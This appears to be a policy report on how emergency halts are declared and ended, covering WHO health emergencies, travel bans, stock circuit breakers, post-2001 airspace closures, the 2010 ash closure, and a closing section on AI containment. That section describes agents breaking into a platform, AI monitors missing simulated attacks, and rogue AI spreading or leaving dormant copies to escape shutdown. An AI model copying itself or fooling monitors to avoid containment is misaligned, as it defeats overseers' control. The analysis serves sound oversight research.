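The WHO's committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Fewer than 600 cases had been confirmed, and some members thought it was too early because so few were outside China. The committee offered to meet again within about ten days, and Tedros, who had succeeded Chan, did not declare an emergency. By 30 January there were nearly 8,000 confirmed cases and evidence that the virus was passing between people in several other countries. The committee now supported a declaration almost unanimously, and Tedros declared the emergency that day.

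Some of that increase came from wider testing, but eight days is a long time in an epidemic growing so quickly. Tedros had the authority to declare an emergency on 23 January, but he treated the committee's support as necessary, so its uncertainty delayed the declaration. Members also disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing, and suggested an intermediate alert. Countries rejected a proposal for one when they negotiated the 2024 amendments.

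### Mpox, 2022

Tedros used his discretion differently two years later. In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease that was spreading mainly among men who have sex with men. It met again on 21 July and reached no consensus, with nine members against a declaration and six in favour. Opponents pointed to the small number of deaths and feared that a declaration would increase stigma. Supporters thought there was still a chance to stop the disease from establishing itself in new countries. Tedros sided with the minority and declared an emergency on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing.

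The relevant rules were the same as in January 2020, but he used them differently. He still did not decide quickly. Reported cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 in the month between the two meetings. They began to fall soon afterwards, but little of the fall can be credited to the declaration, because men at risk were changing their behaviour and some countries were offering vaccines.

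In 2026 Tedros went further and declared an emergency before the committee had met. He seems to have learned not to wait for a consensus, but his final term ends in August 2027, and nothing in the IHR prevents his successor from waiting for one again.

### How often do governments ignore the advice?

The best counts of states that departed from WHO advice come from the West African Ebola epidemic, when the WHO advised against general bans on travel and trade. Stocking's panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO member states had imposed travel bans or other measures the WHO had not called for. Rhymer and Speare (2017), in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, counted 58 countries, about 30%, that exceeded or disregarded the advice. Australia and Canada, both rich countries with strong health systems, stopped issuing visas to people from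 the affected countries.

Compliance was lower still with COVID-19. The WHO advised against travel restrictions on 30 January 2020. By 20 April, the UN's tourism agency found restrictions in all 217 destinations it tracked. This figure is an imperfect measure of noncompliance, because the WHO had accepted by the end of February that short restrictions could be justified early in an outbreak.

In May 2026, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade. Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026) reported that the United States announced an entry ban the next day. AsiaOne's *Ebola travel restrictions 2026* (2026), MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* and Pulse Uganda's *More countries impose travel restrictions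 on Uganda* (2026) list eight governments that had barred some travellers or closed a border by about the start of June.

| Government | Whom or what it stopped | Announced length |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-citizens recently in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan, later including permanent residents | 30 days |
| Jordan | Travellers from the DRC and Uganda, except Jordanians | 30 days |
| Bahrain | Foreigners recently in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan | 30 days |
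| Rwanda | Foreigners recently in the DRC | Not reported |
| Canada | Residents of the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan | 90 days |
| Bahamas | Residents of the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan | 30 days |
| Mexico | Travellers recently in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan | Not reported |
| Uganda | Most crossings from the DRC, but not cargo, aid or security operations | Four weeks |

The count of eight is far lower than 58, but it comes from press lists covering a few weeks, whereas Rhymer and Speare studied a whole epidemic. It is too early to conclude that compliance has improved.

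Governments had a reasonable argument for these measures. IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans* (2026) quotes the US order, which presented the ban as a way to gain time for a full risk assessment. Restrictions can sometimes gain time. Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) modelled the early spread of COVID-19 and estimated that travel restrictions sharply reduced cases exported from China for a few weeks, but had little lasting effect unless countries also reduced transmission at home. The WHO's claim that border closures "have no basis in science" is therefore too sweeping as a general rule.

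The argument is weaker for Ebola than for COVID-19, since people with Ebola are not usually infectious until they have symptoms. The WHO wanted affected countries to screen all departing travellers and to stop known contacts of patients from travelling. But symptoms can take 21 days to appear, so screening misses people still incubating the virus. Health workers had also listed only 65 contacts when there were already 246 suspected cases. A cautious government could reasonably doubt that the DRC would find every exposed traveller.

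The WHO soon softened its own wording. In its recommendations of 22 May, it said only that it did not recommend flight suspensions or entry bans "at the time", and it asked governments to report any travel measures they took.

### The price of reporting early

On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant to the WHO, which named it Omicron two days later. Britain announced on 25 November that it would halt flights from six southern African countries, and the United States restricted travel from eight. By 28 November, the WHO counted 56 countries with travel measures aimed at the variant. Dutch scientists then found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. Many governments were restricting travel from the countries that had found the variant, although it was already spreading elsewhere.

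South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing. The flight bans also delayed the chemicals its laboratories needed to study the variant.

Uganda made much the same complaint in 2026. It had confirmed only 19 cases and two deaths by mid-June, when New Vision's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026) reported its objections. Officials also told Tedros that the WHO had hurt tourism by publishing Uganda's figures together with the DRC's much larger ones. According to The Observer, the WHO then changed how it reported them. allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026) reports that Tedros, visiting Kampala, asked governments to reconsider the restrictions because Uganda was reporting openly. But Uganda had itself closed its border with the DRC in May, despite the WHO's objections,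 as AJMC (2026) noted.

A simple comparison shows how restrictions discourage reporting. Suppose a government that reports early gains *a*, from foreign help and a smaller outbreak, and loses *R* to travel and trade restrictions. If it stays silent, there is a chance *d* that someone else reveals the outbreak. It then suffers the restrictions anyway, plus a further loss *S* to its reputation. Reporting is the better choice when

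*a* + *d·S* > (1 − *d*)·*R*

With invented figures of $20 million for *a*, $50 million for *S* and $100 million for *R*, the government does better to report only if the chance of exposure is above 53%. If restrictions cost half as much, the threshold falls to 30%. The WHO can therefore encourage early reports by getting better at finding outbreaks itself, which raises *d*, or by persuading other governments to impose milder restrictions, which lowers *R*. So far it has had more success in finding outbreaks.

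It is hard to measure how much reporting the restrictions prevent, because successful concealment leaves no record. After Omicron, South African scientists still reported two more variants within months. But their laboratories were well connected abroad, so others would probably have learned of the variants soon anyway. A government with weaker laboratories and an economy that depends on tourism might choose not to report.

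Countries that have reported no cases also face restrictions. Several of the 2026 bans covered South Sudan, which had no documented case when the WHO issued its recommendations on 22 May. If staying silent doesn't protect a country from restrictions, its government loses less by reporting cases, but this is a poor way to encourage honesty.

Expected restrictions can also delay a declaration. In June 2019, after Ebola had crossed from the DRC into Uganda, the committee advised against declaring an emergency, partly because border closures could harm the response and the DRC's economy. The WHO declared one a month later.

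### What an alarm without force achieves

In *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the WHO could have declared an emergency at its emergency committee's first meeting, on 22 January 2020. The panel was at least as critical of governments, most of which waited to see what would happen after the declaration. It called February 2020 a lost month.

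The panel blamed the rules as well as the people applying them, finding that the IHR did more to constrain rapid action than to help it. It wanted the WHO to be able to publish outbreak information without the government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. It also wanted declarations to rest on the precautionary principle, which means acting on a serious danger before the evidence is complete. The 2024 amendments made much smaller changes than the panel wanted.

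Defenders of declarations reply that declarations attract attention and money even though nobody has to obey them. There is some evidence for this. The World Bank announced up to $300 million for the DRC's Ebola response in July 2019, a week after the WHO declared an emergency. However, the WHO tends to declare an emergency when an outbreak is getting worse, so donors might have responded to the worsening outbreak rather than the declaration.

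The outbreak of 2026 is a harder case for the defenders. The WHO acted after only ten confirmed cases, yet its *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the DRC by 17 November. Daily Sabah reports that infections and deaths have risen about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic. The response was short of money, and some health workers had gone unpaid since August. Armed conflict and attacks on medical teams kept responders out of many places.

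Uganda received the same declaration on the same day. It had no new cases after 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The declaration was early for both countries, so the difference must come mostly from the size of the initial outbreak and what each government could do in response. An early declaration probably helps where a working health service can use the extra time.

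### The sovereignty objection

Some governments think the WHO already has too much power. In July 2025 Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Health Secretary, formally rejected the 2024 amendments. They argued that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions in response to vaguely defined risks, and that officials had written them without enough public input. They also objected that the United States would be bound unless it rejected the text by a deadline. They believed that elected governments should make American health policy, and that international rules should not infringe Americans' speech, privacy or personal liberty.

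The WHO replied that it cannot order lockdowns and that the amendments leave every country's sovereignty intact. It is clearly right on the legal point. The US entry ban of May 2026 went against its advice. The United States had rejected the amendments by then, but countries that accepted them were equally free to ignore WHO travel advice.

The objection is more persuasive when it concerns the WHO's influence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube removed videos that contradicted the WHO's medical guidance, so advice that bound no government still affected what people could publish. Kennedy warned that the amendments would open the way to more censorship and propaganda. But YouTube chose that policy itself under the old rules, so rejecting the amendments would not have prevented it.

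The US position has also changed with its governments. Habibi and colleagues trace the latest effort to amend the IHR to the United States, which wanted to strengthen an existing instrument and was reluctant to negotiate a new one. It also proposed the earlier change that cut countries' deadline for rejecting amendments from eighteen months to ten.

Ten countries besides the United States rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven did so for procedural reasons, because they needed parliamentary approval first. The other three, Argentina, Israel and Italy, appear to have shared the US concern about sovereignty.

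President Trump had already ordered the United States to leave the WHO on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. His order cited the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states' political influence and the size of US payments. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The WHO responded that it had always acted impartially and had recommended masks and vaccines but never mandates or lockdowns. It also said the departure made the United States and the world less safe.

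It is less clear whether the United States is still bound by the older version of the IHR. Leaving the WHO may not have ended its obligations, since countries outside the organisation, such as Liechtenstein, can be parties to the rules. When the United States left, the WHO lost its largest donor, less than four months before it had to raise money for the Ebola response.

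## How do emergency halts end?

A halt can end after a set time, once someone shows that a stated condition holds, in stages, or by a new decision. Most halts combine two or more of these. The US market-wide circuit breaker ends after a set time, but each stock then reopens through an auction. After 11 September 2001, the FAA let aircraft back in stages, and private aircraft could not return to Washington's Reagan National Airport until 2005. European regulators ended the volcanic ash closure of April 2010 by replacing a condition that airlines could not meet with one that they could. The WHO's emergency advice lapses after three months unless the Director-General renews it, and renewals for polio have continued since 2014.

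### The auction after the fifteen minutes

A market-wide halt stops trading in each stock for at least 15 minutes. During the halt, traders enter and cancel orders, which wait in a queue. The stock's primary listing exchange then finds the single price at which the most shares can trade.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a stock last traded at $100 and that these orders are waiting when the auction runs.

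| Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|
| 200 shares at $98 or less | 300 shares at $94 or more |
| 300 shares at $97 or less | 300 shares at $95 or more |
| 400 shares at $96 or less | 400 shares at $96 or more |
| 500 shares at $95 or less | 500 shares at $97 or more |

At each possible price, the exchange adds up the shares that buyers would buy and the shares that sellers would sell. The smaller total is the number of shares that can trade at that price.

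| Price | Buyers would take | Sellers would sell | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $98 | 200 | 1,500 | 200 |
| $97 | 500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| **$96** | **900** | **1,000** | **900** |
| $95 | 1,400 | 600 | 600 |
| $94 | 1,400 | 300 | 300 |

The stock reopens at $96. The buyer who would have paid $98 pays $96, and the seller who would have accepted $94 receives $96. Ordinary trading then resumes with 500 shares wanted at $95 and 100 for sale at $96.

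In continuous trading, the price would have depended on which orders arrived first. If the seller willing to take $94 had arrived when the only buyer was offering $95, they would have traded at $95, even if someone willing to pay $98 arrived a minute later. The auction gives buyers time to arrive, which matters most when prices are falling fast. If no buyer and seller can agree on a price, the auction ends with a published quote and no trade.

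According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, other exchanges cannot resume trading in a stock until they receive its new price bands, so in effect they must wait for the primary exchange to reopen it.

The group also looked for signs that the halts of March 2020 had been too short, reasoning that many single-stock pauses soon after reopening might mean prices had not had time to adjust. These pauses were most common on 16 March, when most S&P 500 stocks had not yet opened before the halt. Stocks resumed trading fastest on 18 March, when they had all been trading for hours before the halt. Fifteen minutes therefore seems long enough for a stock with a recent price and perhaps a little short for one without. Single-stock pauses limit the damage from reopening too soon, because one company's shares can stop again while the rest of the market trades.

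After a 20% fall, trading stops until the following morning. The main exchanges had differed over how to reopen, but in March 2020 they agreed to open as on any other day. Without that agreement, traders would face an unfamiliar procedure the morning after one of the worst days in the market's history. The exchanges tested the arrangement across the industry that September.

### Four trading days without an end date

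US stock exchanges had not yet opened when the attacks of 11 September 2001 began, so the circuit breaker did not apply. The exchanges stayed closed until Monday 17 September, the longest closure since the banking crisis of 1933. No rule set the length, so the heads of the exchanges, government officials and the large brokerage firms decided it among themselves as the week went on.

The New York Stock Exchange's trading floor was largely undamaged, but the collapse of the towers had cut power and telephone lines across lower Manhattan, and many brokers had lost their offices. Nasdaq, which had no trading floor, could perhaps have opened sooner, but without many of its largest brokers, its prices would have reflected only part of the usual orders. The exchanges and brokers tested their connections over the weekend, and the markets reopened together once the connections worked.

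The Dow fell 7.1% that Monday, short of the 10% that would then have triggered a halt. The fall is weak evidence that the exchanges reopened too early, because they had been waiting for working connections, and those handled record trading volume. But investors had spent four trading days unable to sell and not knowing when they could.

### How the aircraft came back

A week after the September 11 attacks, the FAA's director of air traffic wrote in a memo to his staff that they had restarted the system "a little at a time, in accordance with national security interests" (quoted in Dwyre). Airlines had resumed flying within two days, but some private flying took much longer to return.

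| Date | What could fly again |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2001 | Diverted airliners, to finish their journeys |
| 13 September | Airliners, from airports with the new security measures in place |
| 14 September | Private aircraft under instrument flight rules, away from New York and Washington |
| Later in September | Private aircraft flying by sight, outside the airspace around the largest cities |
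| 4 October | A limited number of airliners at Reagan National |
| 18 October 2005 | A limited number of private aircraft at Reagan National |

Mineta, the Transportation Secretary, reopened the airspace to airlines at 11:00 a.m. on 13 September, but each airport first had to meet new conditions. For example, airlines had to search their aircraft, and airports had to stop kerbside check-in and keep people without tickets away from the gates. Airlines returned before private aircraft because they carried the most people and could screen them, while an owner flying a small aircraft from a grass field had no one to screen him.

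Returning in stages also made a single step easier to reverse. Crop-dusters had resumed work by the time investigators found signs that terrorists had been interested in them. The FAA grounded them again on 23 September for about two days, while airline flights continued.

Reagan National was the hardest case because aircraft approaching it pass within a minute or two's flight of the Pentagon and the White House. It reopened with a small part of its normal schedule, and passengers had to stay seated for the half hour after take-off and the half hour before landing. Private aircraft could not return for four years. In 2003 Congress required a plan for their return, and two years later the government readmitted them under a quota of 48 flights a day, with background checks and an armed officer on board. Officials had good reason to be cautious, but nobody had said what evidence would end the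 ban, and it lasted long after airlines had returned to a nearly full schedule.

### Canada writes its rules in six hours

Canada kept its airspace wholly or partly closed for four days. Officials first allowed individual flights on humanitarian grounds. Cader describes the case of Pat Ryan, who was stuck in Deer Lake, Newfoundland. His company had lost 200 employees in the attack on the World Trade Center, and its services included grief counselling after air disasters. A colleague telephoned the Situation Centre, the official who answered walked over to John Read, and Read let Ryan's aircraft leave for Chicago.

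Commercial flights had to wait for new security rules that were compatible with the ones American officials were still writing. Transport Canada usually takes two years to process one set of security regulations, but in the two weeks after the attacks it processed ten sets, at about six hours each. The closure lasted only four days, so the department must have reopened the airspace with some of these rules in place and added the rest later.

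Some of the work was oddly detailed. One official remembered hours of debate about whether to ban all knives, including how to tell a plastic steak knife from a plastic butter knife. Airlines could call a phone number with questions about the new rules, but after someone gave it out on national television, it received up to 5,000 calls a day. About twenty calls came from dog owners who could not fly their animals to a show in London because the first rules banned air cargo.

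Officials moved this fast by dropping most of the normal procedure, which presumably exists to catch mistakes. If they had drafted and reviewed reopening rules beforehand, they could have spent those four days adapting them instead of writing them from scratch.

### Volcanic ash over Europe, 2010

Volcanic ash melts inside a jet engine and can stop it. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways 747 failed after it flew into an ash cloud over Indonesia, and the crew restarted them in time to land. International guidance afterwards told pilots to avoid ash at any concentration, and engine makers had never certified a safe amount. Avoiding all ash works where traffic is light and aircraft can fly around the cloud.

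On 14 April 2010 an explosive eruption began at Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, and the wind carried its ash over some of the busiest airspace in the world. Starting the next day, one country after another stopped clearing flights. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, counted more than 100,000 cancelled flights over eight days and about 10 million affected passengers. On 18 April about four in five European flights did not operate.

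The guidance implied that airspace could reopen wherever it was free of ash. But nobody could remove the ash, and when the same volcano erupted in 1821, it remained active for more than a year. Over the weekend, airlines flew test flights without passengers and reported no damage. On 19 April, EU transport ministers agreed to divide the airspace into zones by level of contamination.

The next day Britain's Civil Aviation Authority announced that manufacturers had accepted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. Between 0.2 and 2 milligrams, airlines could fly with extra precautions such as more frequent inspections. British airports began to reopen that night. In May the regulator allowed flights at up to 4 milligrams, for a limited time and only where the manufacturer agreed.

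Manufacturers had much less evidence on 15 April than on 20 April, and scientists in Copenhagen and Reykjavik later found the early ash unusually sharp and abrasive. The closure may therefore have been necessary, even though manufacturers accepted a limit within six days, once airlines were losing large sums. Regulators and manufacturers had failed earlier, by not studying tolerable concentrations in the decades when they could have. The new limit was also weak because it applied mostly to concentrations forecast by a computer model, with few direct measurements to check them. An aircraft in a zone forecast at 1 milligram might have met 3.

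### Health advice that expires and emergencies that don't

The Emergency Committee also advises the Director-General on ending a health emergency (WHO, 2023). The affected country can propose an end too. The three-month limit applies only to the temporary recommendations, so the emergency continues until the Director-General ends it.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 472 |
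| Polio | 5 May 2014 | In force in November 2026 | Over 4,500 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 599 |
| Zika and birth defects | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 291 |
| Ebola, eastern DRC | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 345 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 1,191 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 292 |
| Mpox, new strain | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 387 |
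| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In force in November 2026 | – |

The second mpox emergency lasted 387 days, which is also the median for the seven emergencies that have ended. After declaring it, Tedros updated his recommendations in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. The committee met again on 4 September 2025, and he ended the emergency the next day (WHO, 2025). He cited sustained falls in cases and deaths and a better understanding of how the disease spread.

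Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, extended its own continental mpox emergency that same week because it did not think the decline was stable enough yet, as CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency* reports. Neither Africa CDC nor the WHO had a numerical threshold for ending an emergency, so their expert committees could reasonably disagree over the same downward trend.

The WHO can also end an emergency while keeping its advice in force. When Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency and the first mpox emergency in May 2023, the temporary recommendations stayed in place for three more months. In August he replaced them with standing recommendations for managing the two diseases over the long term, which Nannini and Burci (2024), in *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, call a landmark. He later extended the mpox recommendations,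 first to August 2025 and then again, as WHO's *Extension of the Standing Recommendations for mpox* (2025) records.

### Twelve years of polio

The polio emergency has lasted nearly four times as long as the COVID-19 emergency. The committee has met about every three months since 2014, as the Director-General requested. *Polio*, a page from the British travel-health service TravelHealthPro, still listed the emergency in November 2026 and recorded a 46th committee meeting on 30 September.

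The reviews have not always been prompt. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* dates the 45th meeting and the extension that followed it to May 2026. But the committee's statement appeared only on 25 August, and Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) reports that the measures will continue for three months from 21 August.

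Under Article 15 of the IHR, temporary recommendations also may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration they relate to. The polio recommendations reached that limit in May 2015 but continued. The most likely justification is that the Director-General treats each finding that the emergency persists as a new determination, which restarts the count. If so, the IHR place no effective limit on renewals.

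The danger has shrunk a great deal, though not steadily. Wild poliovirus caused 359 cases in nine countries in 2014, 22 in 2017 and 176 in 2019. In 2026 it had caused four by August, three in Afghanistan and one in Pakistan. The committee still voted unanimously to continue, and warned against treating the decline as proof that vaccination campaigns were good enough to eradicate the virus. Vaccinators still could not reach an estimated 250,000 children in one part of north-western Pakistan.

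This caution is statistically sound because the remaining type of wild poliovirus paralyses roughly one in 200 of the people it infects. If 200 people catch it, the chance that none is paralysed is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%. Pakistan had one case in 2026 but 57 positive environmental samples, so the virus was clearly much more widespread than the case count suggested.

The emergency has also grown to cover strains derived from oral vaccine, whose weakened virus can circulate where few people are immune and regain the ability to paralyse. These strains had caused 409 cases by early October 2020, against 121 from wild virus, according to WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020). So eliminating wild polio would not necessarily end the emergency. In the same statement, the committee acknowledged concerns about how long the emergency had lasted but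 concluded that the situation was still "extraordinary". After twelve years, "extraordinary" has lost much of its meaning, and governments may take the next declaration less seriously.

Individual countries can lose their infected status while the emergency continues. Under the criteria in the 2020 statement, the committee normally counts a country as no longer infected 12 months after its last case or positive sample, plus one month for testing and reporting. If some test results are still outstanding, the country waits longer. It then goes on a watch list for another 12 months. China last detected a vaccine-derived strain on 18 August 2019, so the 13 months ended on 18 September 2020, and the committee had moved it to the watch list by its meeting on 14 October. Twenty-one countries and territories changed status at the meeting in September 2026, although the emergency continued.

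### Early, overdue or about right

The cases differ a good deal in the evidence they required, and that affected when they ended.

| Halt | Evidence required to reopen | Too early? | Overdue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker, March 2020 | None that selling had eased; an auction for each stock | Probably not | No |
| US exchanges, 2001 | Brokers' connections worked in tests | No | Probably not |
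| US airlines, 2001 | New security measures at each airport | No sign of it | No |
| Private flights at Reagan National | Nothing stated in advance | No | Yes |
| European ash closure, 2010 | No ash at first, later ash below a set limit | No known accident | Yes, until regulators changed the condition |
| Mpox, 2024–25 | Experts' judgement of falling cases | Disputed | No |
| Polio, since 2014 | Experts' judgement of the risk of spread | – | Arguably |

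The circuit breaker and the reopening of the exchanges in 2001 have the best records. In 2001 the exchanges could test what had failed before reopening, and in 2020 they could halt again within seconds if prices collapsed. Ending a halt after a fixed time is safe under those conditions because reopening too early does little harm. It would have been reckless for the 737 MAX because reopening too early could have led to a third crash, which no one could have undone.

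Without a time limit, a halt tends to last as long as the people responsible for it fear being blamed for a disaster more than for excess caution. The WHO's three-month limit forces a review but only partly corrects this, because the committee loses little by renewing and would face severe criticism if polio spread after it stopped renewing.

Of these cases, the polio recommendations probably have the best-designed condition for ending a measure. Infected countries are supposed to make sure that people are vaccinated before they travel abroad. They can drop this measure after six months without a new infection if they also document high-quality eradication work in every infected and high-risk area. A country without those records must keep the measure until it qualifies as no longer infected, which takes at least thirteen months. The rule therefore gives governments a reason to produce evidence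 that their controls work, and six months without a new infection does not count as proof that the virus has gone.

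## What would containing an AI across borders involve, and who could order it now?

Containing an AI system across borders would probably take several measures at once, and private companies control most of them. A developer can usually stop a model that runs on its own servers, but no single order would stop copies running on other people's computers. As of the end of 2026, the European Union can make a developer withdraw a model from the EU market. The United States has no law written to let an official halt a dangerous model, and no international body can order containment.

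### The measures and their holders

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act. It needs computers to run on, accounts to log in to and networks to reach them. Containment takes away one or more of these. The speeds in the table are rough estimates that assume the holder has prepared and has already decided to act.

| Measure | Who holds the control | Speed | What else it disrupts |
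|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Its developer | Minutes | Other customers' work with the model, unless the developer can single out one agent |
| Suspend cloud computing | The company that rents out the servers | Minutes to hours | Everything else the customer runs there |
| Revoke accounts and credentials | Whoever issued them, such as a bank, employer or email provider | Minutes for each issuer | People and programs that share the account |
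| Isolate a network | The organisation that runs it, or its internet provider | Minutes to hours | Email, payments and often telephones |
| Limit international traffic | Telecoms and cable operators in each country | Hours to days | Trade, banking and most communication abroad |

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that each measure can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or all traffic between two networks, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Narrow measures do less damage, but whoever orders one has to know where the incident is coming from, which control would stop it, who owns that control and how to reach them. Someone must then check that the measure worked.

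Suppose an agent built on a Californian company's model runs on rented servers in Ireland and uses stolen passwords to take money from a bank in Brazil. The bank can cancel the passwords, which stops this theft, but the agent can then try another bank. The Californian company can cut off access to its model, though the agent might switch to a different one. The cloud company can suspend the servers, which stops the agent unless it has a copy elsewhere. The bank will probably notice the theft first, but it has the weakest of the three controls and may not know which model or servers are involved.

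Gruetzemacher sorts such measures into three classes by severity. The mildest includes automatic kill switches and isolating particular systems. The middle class includes shutting down networks and denying an AI access to computing across a country. The most severe includes shutting down electricity and factories, and he would accept its catastrophic side effects only to prevent an existential disaster. Most of the measures in the table fall into the two milder classes.

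### Compared with aircraft, trades and travellers

The precedents suggest four questions about any activity someone may need to halt. Is there a control point? Is there an agreed measure of danger? Can the activity safely stay stopped? Do the responders depend on what they would shut off?

| | Control point | Agreed measurement | Safe resting state | Responders depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
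| Aircraft, 2001 | Mostly, in each country | No | Yes, on the ground | Hardly |
| Stock trades | Yes, in each country | Yes, the S&P 500 | Mostly, for short halts | No |
| Travellers in an epidemic | No, each government controls its own border | Partly, then judgement | Partly, at some cost | Partly, since medical staff and supplies also travel |
| A model on its developer's servers | Yes, the developer | No | Mostly | Partly |
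| Copies elsewhere | No | No | Only if nobody restarts them | Yes, if containment cuts shared networks |

A model on its developer's servers is easier to stop than aircraft, because the developer doesn't need thousands of pilots to cooperate and a stopped model does nothing in storage. Stopping it is still more complicated than pressing a button, because large systems run across many computers at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that there is "no single plug to pull".

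The model's unfinished work may not be as safe to pause as the model itself. An agent that stops while moving a hospital's records to a new system could leave some patients' records in neither system. Businesses whose services depend on the model would also lose those services without warning. A developer can reduce both dangers by letting agents finish or reverse certain tasks, much as the FAA let airborne 737 MAX aircraft continue to a landing. However, this would also give a harmful agent more time to act.

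The lack of an agreed measurement is not the most serious obstacle, since Ben Sliney and successive WHO Directors-General also acted without a set threshold. But they had established ways of collecting reports. AI has no incident reporting system comparable to air traffic control, and the company with the best information is often the one whose model is causing the incident.

Some developers use AI to watch other AI, so a company that halted every copy of its models might also lose its monitoring system. It could avoid this by running the monitor separately, but the monitor would then need its own safeguards.

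### Copies outside the developer's control

A trained model consists largely of its weights, a set of numbers that anyone with the file and suitable computers can run. Some developers publish their weights, and a thief or an escaped agent could copy private ones. Once a copy is running elsewhere, the developer can no longer switch it off, but the owner of each computer can if they know about it and are willing.

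Shutting down every copy of an AI generally gets harder as the number of holders grows, even when all of them want to help. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 20 hosting companies are each running a copy, and each has a 95% chance of shutting it down within an hour. If one company's failure doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. On average, one copy would still be running after the hour. A single holder with the same reliability would succeed 95% of the time.

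Gruetzemacher warns that an AI resisting control might also leave dormant copies on other devices and start again when containment relaxes, so he wants responders to eliminate the threat before they restore networks and computing. Grounding aircraft requires no such step, because a grounded aircraft can't take off again by itself.

If responders can't find the copies of an AI, they might consider cutting international internet traffic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examined whether the United States could shut down the global internet alone and at short notice. It found few, if any, central points from which anyone could do so. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellite and private connections. A partial shutdown might slow an AI's spread, but it would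 not remove copies already running, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and the industrial controls that run infrastructure.

Vermeer's other two options look no better. Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated in space might disable some computers, but would do enormous damage and could look like a nuclear attack. Specialised AI tools for hunting the rogue system are speculative and might escape control themselves. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a catastrophic AI that has already spread across the world. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so the study doesn't show that those would fail in a smaller incident.

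New hardware might eventually make it possible to stop a copy of an AI even after its developer has lost control of it. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, for AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. An authority could stop a copy by withdrawing the licence for the chips it runs on. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to make them resistant to tampering, and countries would have to agree to put the technology in all the most advanced chips. Chips already in use would presumably not be covered.

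### Who can give the order at the end of 2026

Developers can stop an AI system fastest. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI changed its emergency procedure. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This limits *T*, the time for consultation in the first section's comparison of expected losses, to half an hour. It also makes a halt the default when doubt remains, as on the Metropolitan Railway.

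Such a brake depends on the monitor detecting the danger. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that is the company's own judgement in hindsight. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Anthropic reports that the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial, caught eight in every trial, and caught the other 12 in only some trials. The company designed these attacks for the test, so the share missed is a poor guide to how often real attacks would go undetected.

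Governments mostly have slower or blunter powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 93 allows it to request that a developer restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission power over companies that want European customers. But it may first hold discussions with the developer, and removing a model from the European market does not stop it from running elsewhere or disable copies on other people's servers.

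The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains. The President would have to rely on powers that Congress wrote for other emergencies. The Communications Act lets him close or take control of wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. But an AI acting on nobody's orders may not count as a threat of war, and the power covers networks more clearly than AI models. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block transactions involving foreign interests when a threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He might use it to cut off a foreign group renting American servers, but it is poorly suited to containing an American company's own model.

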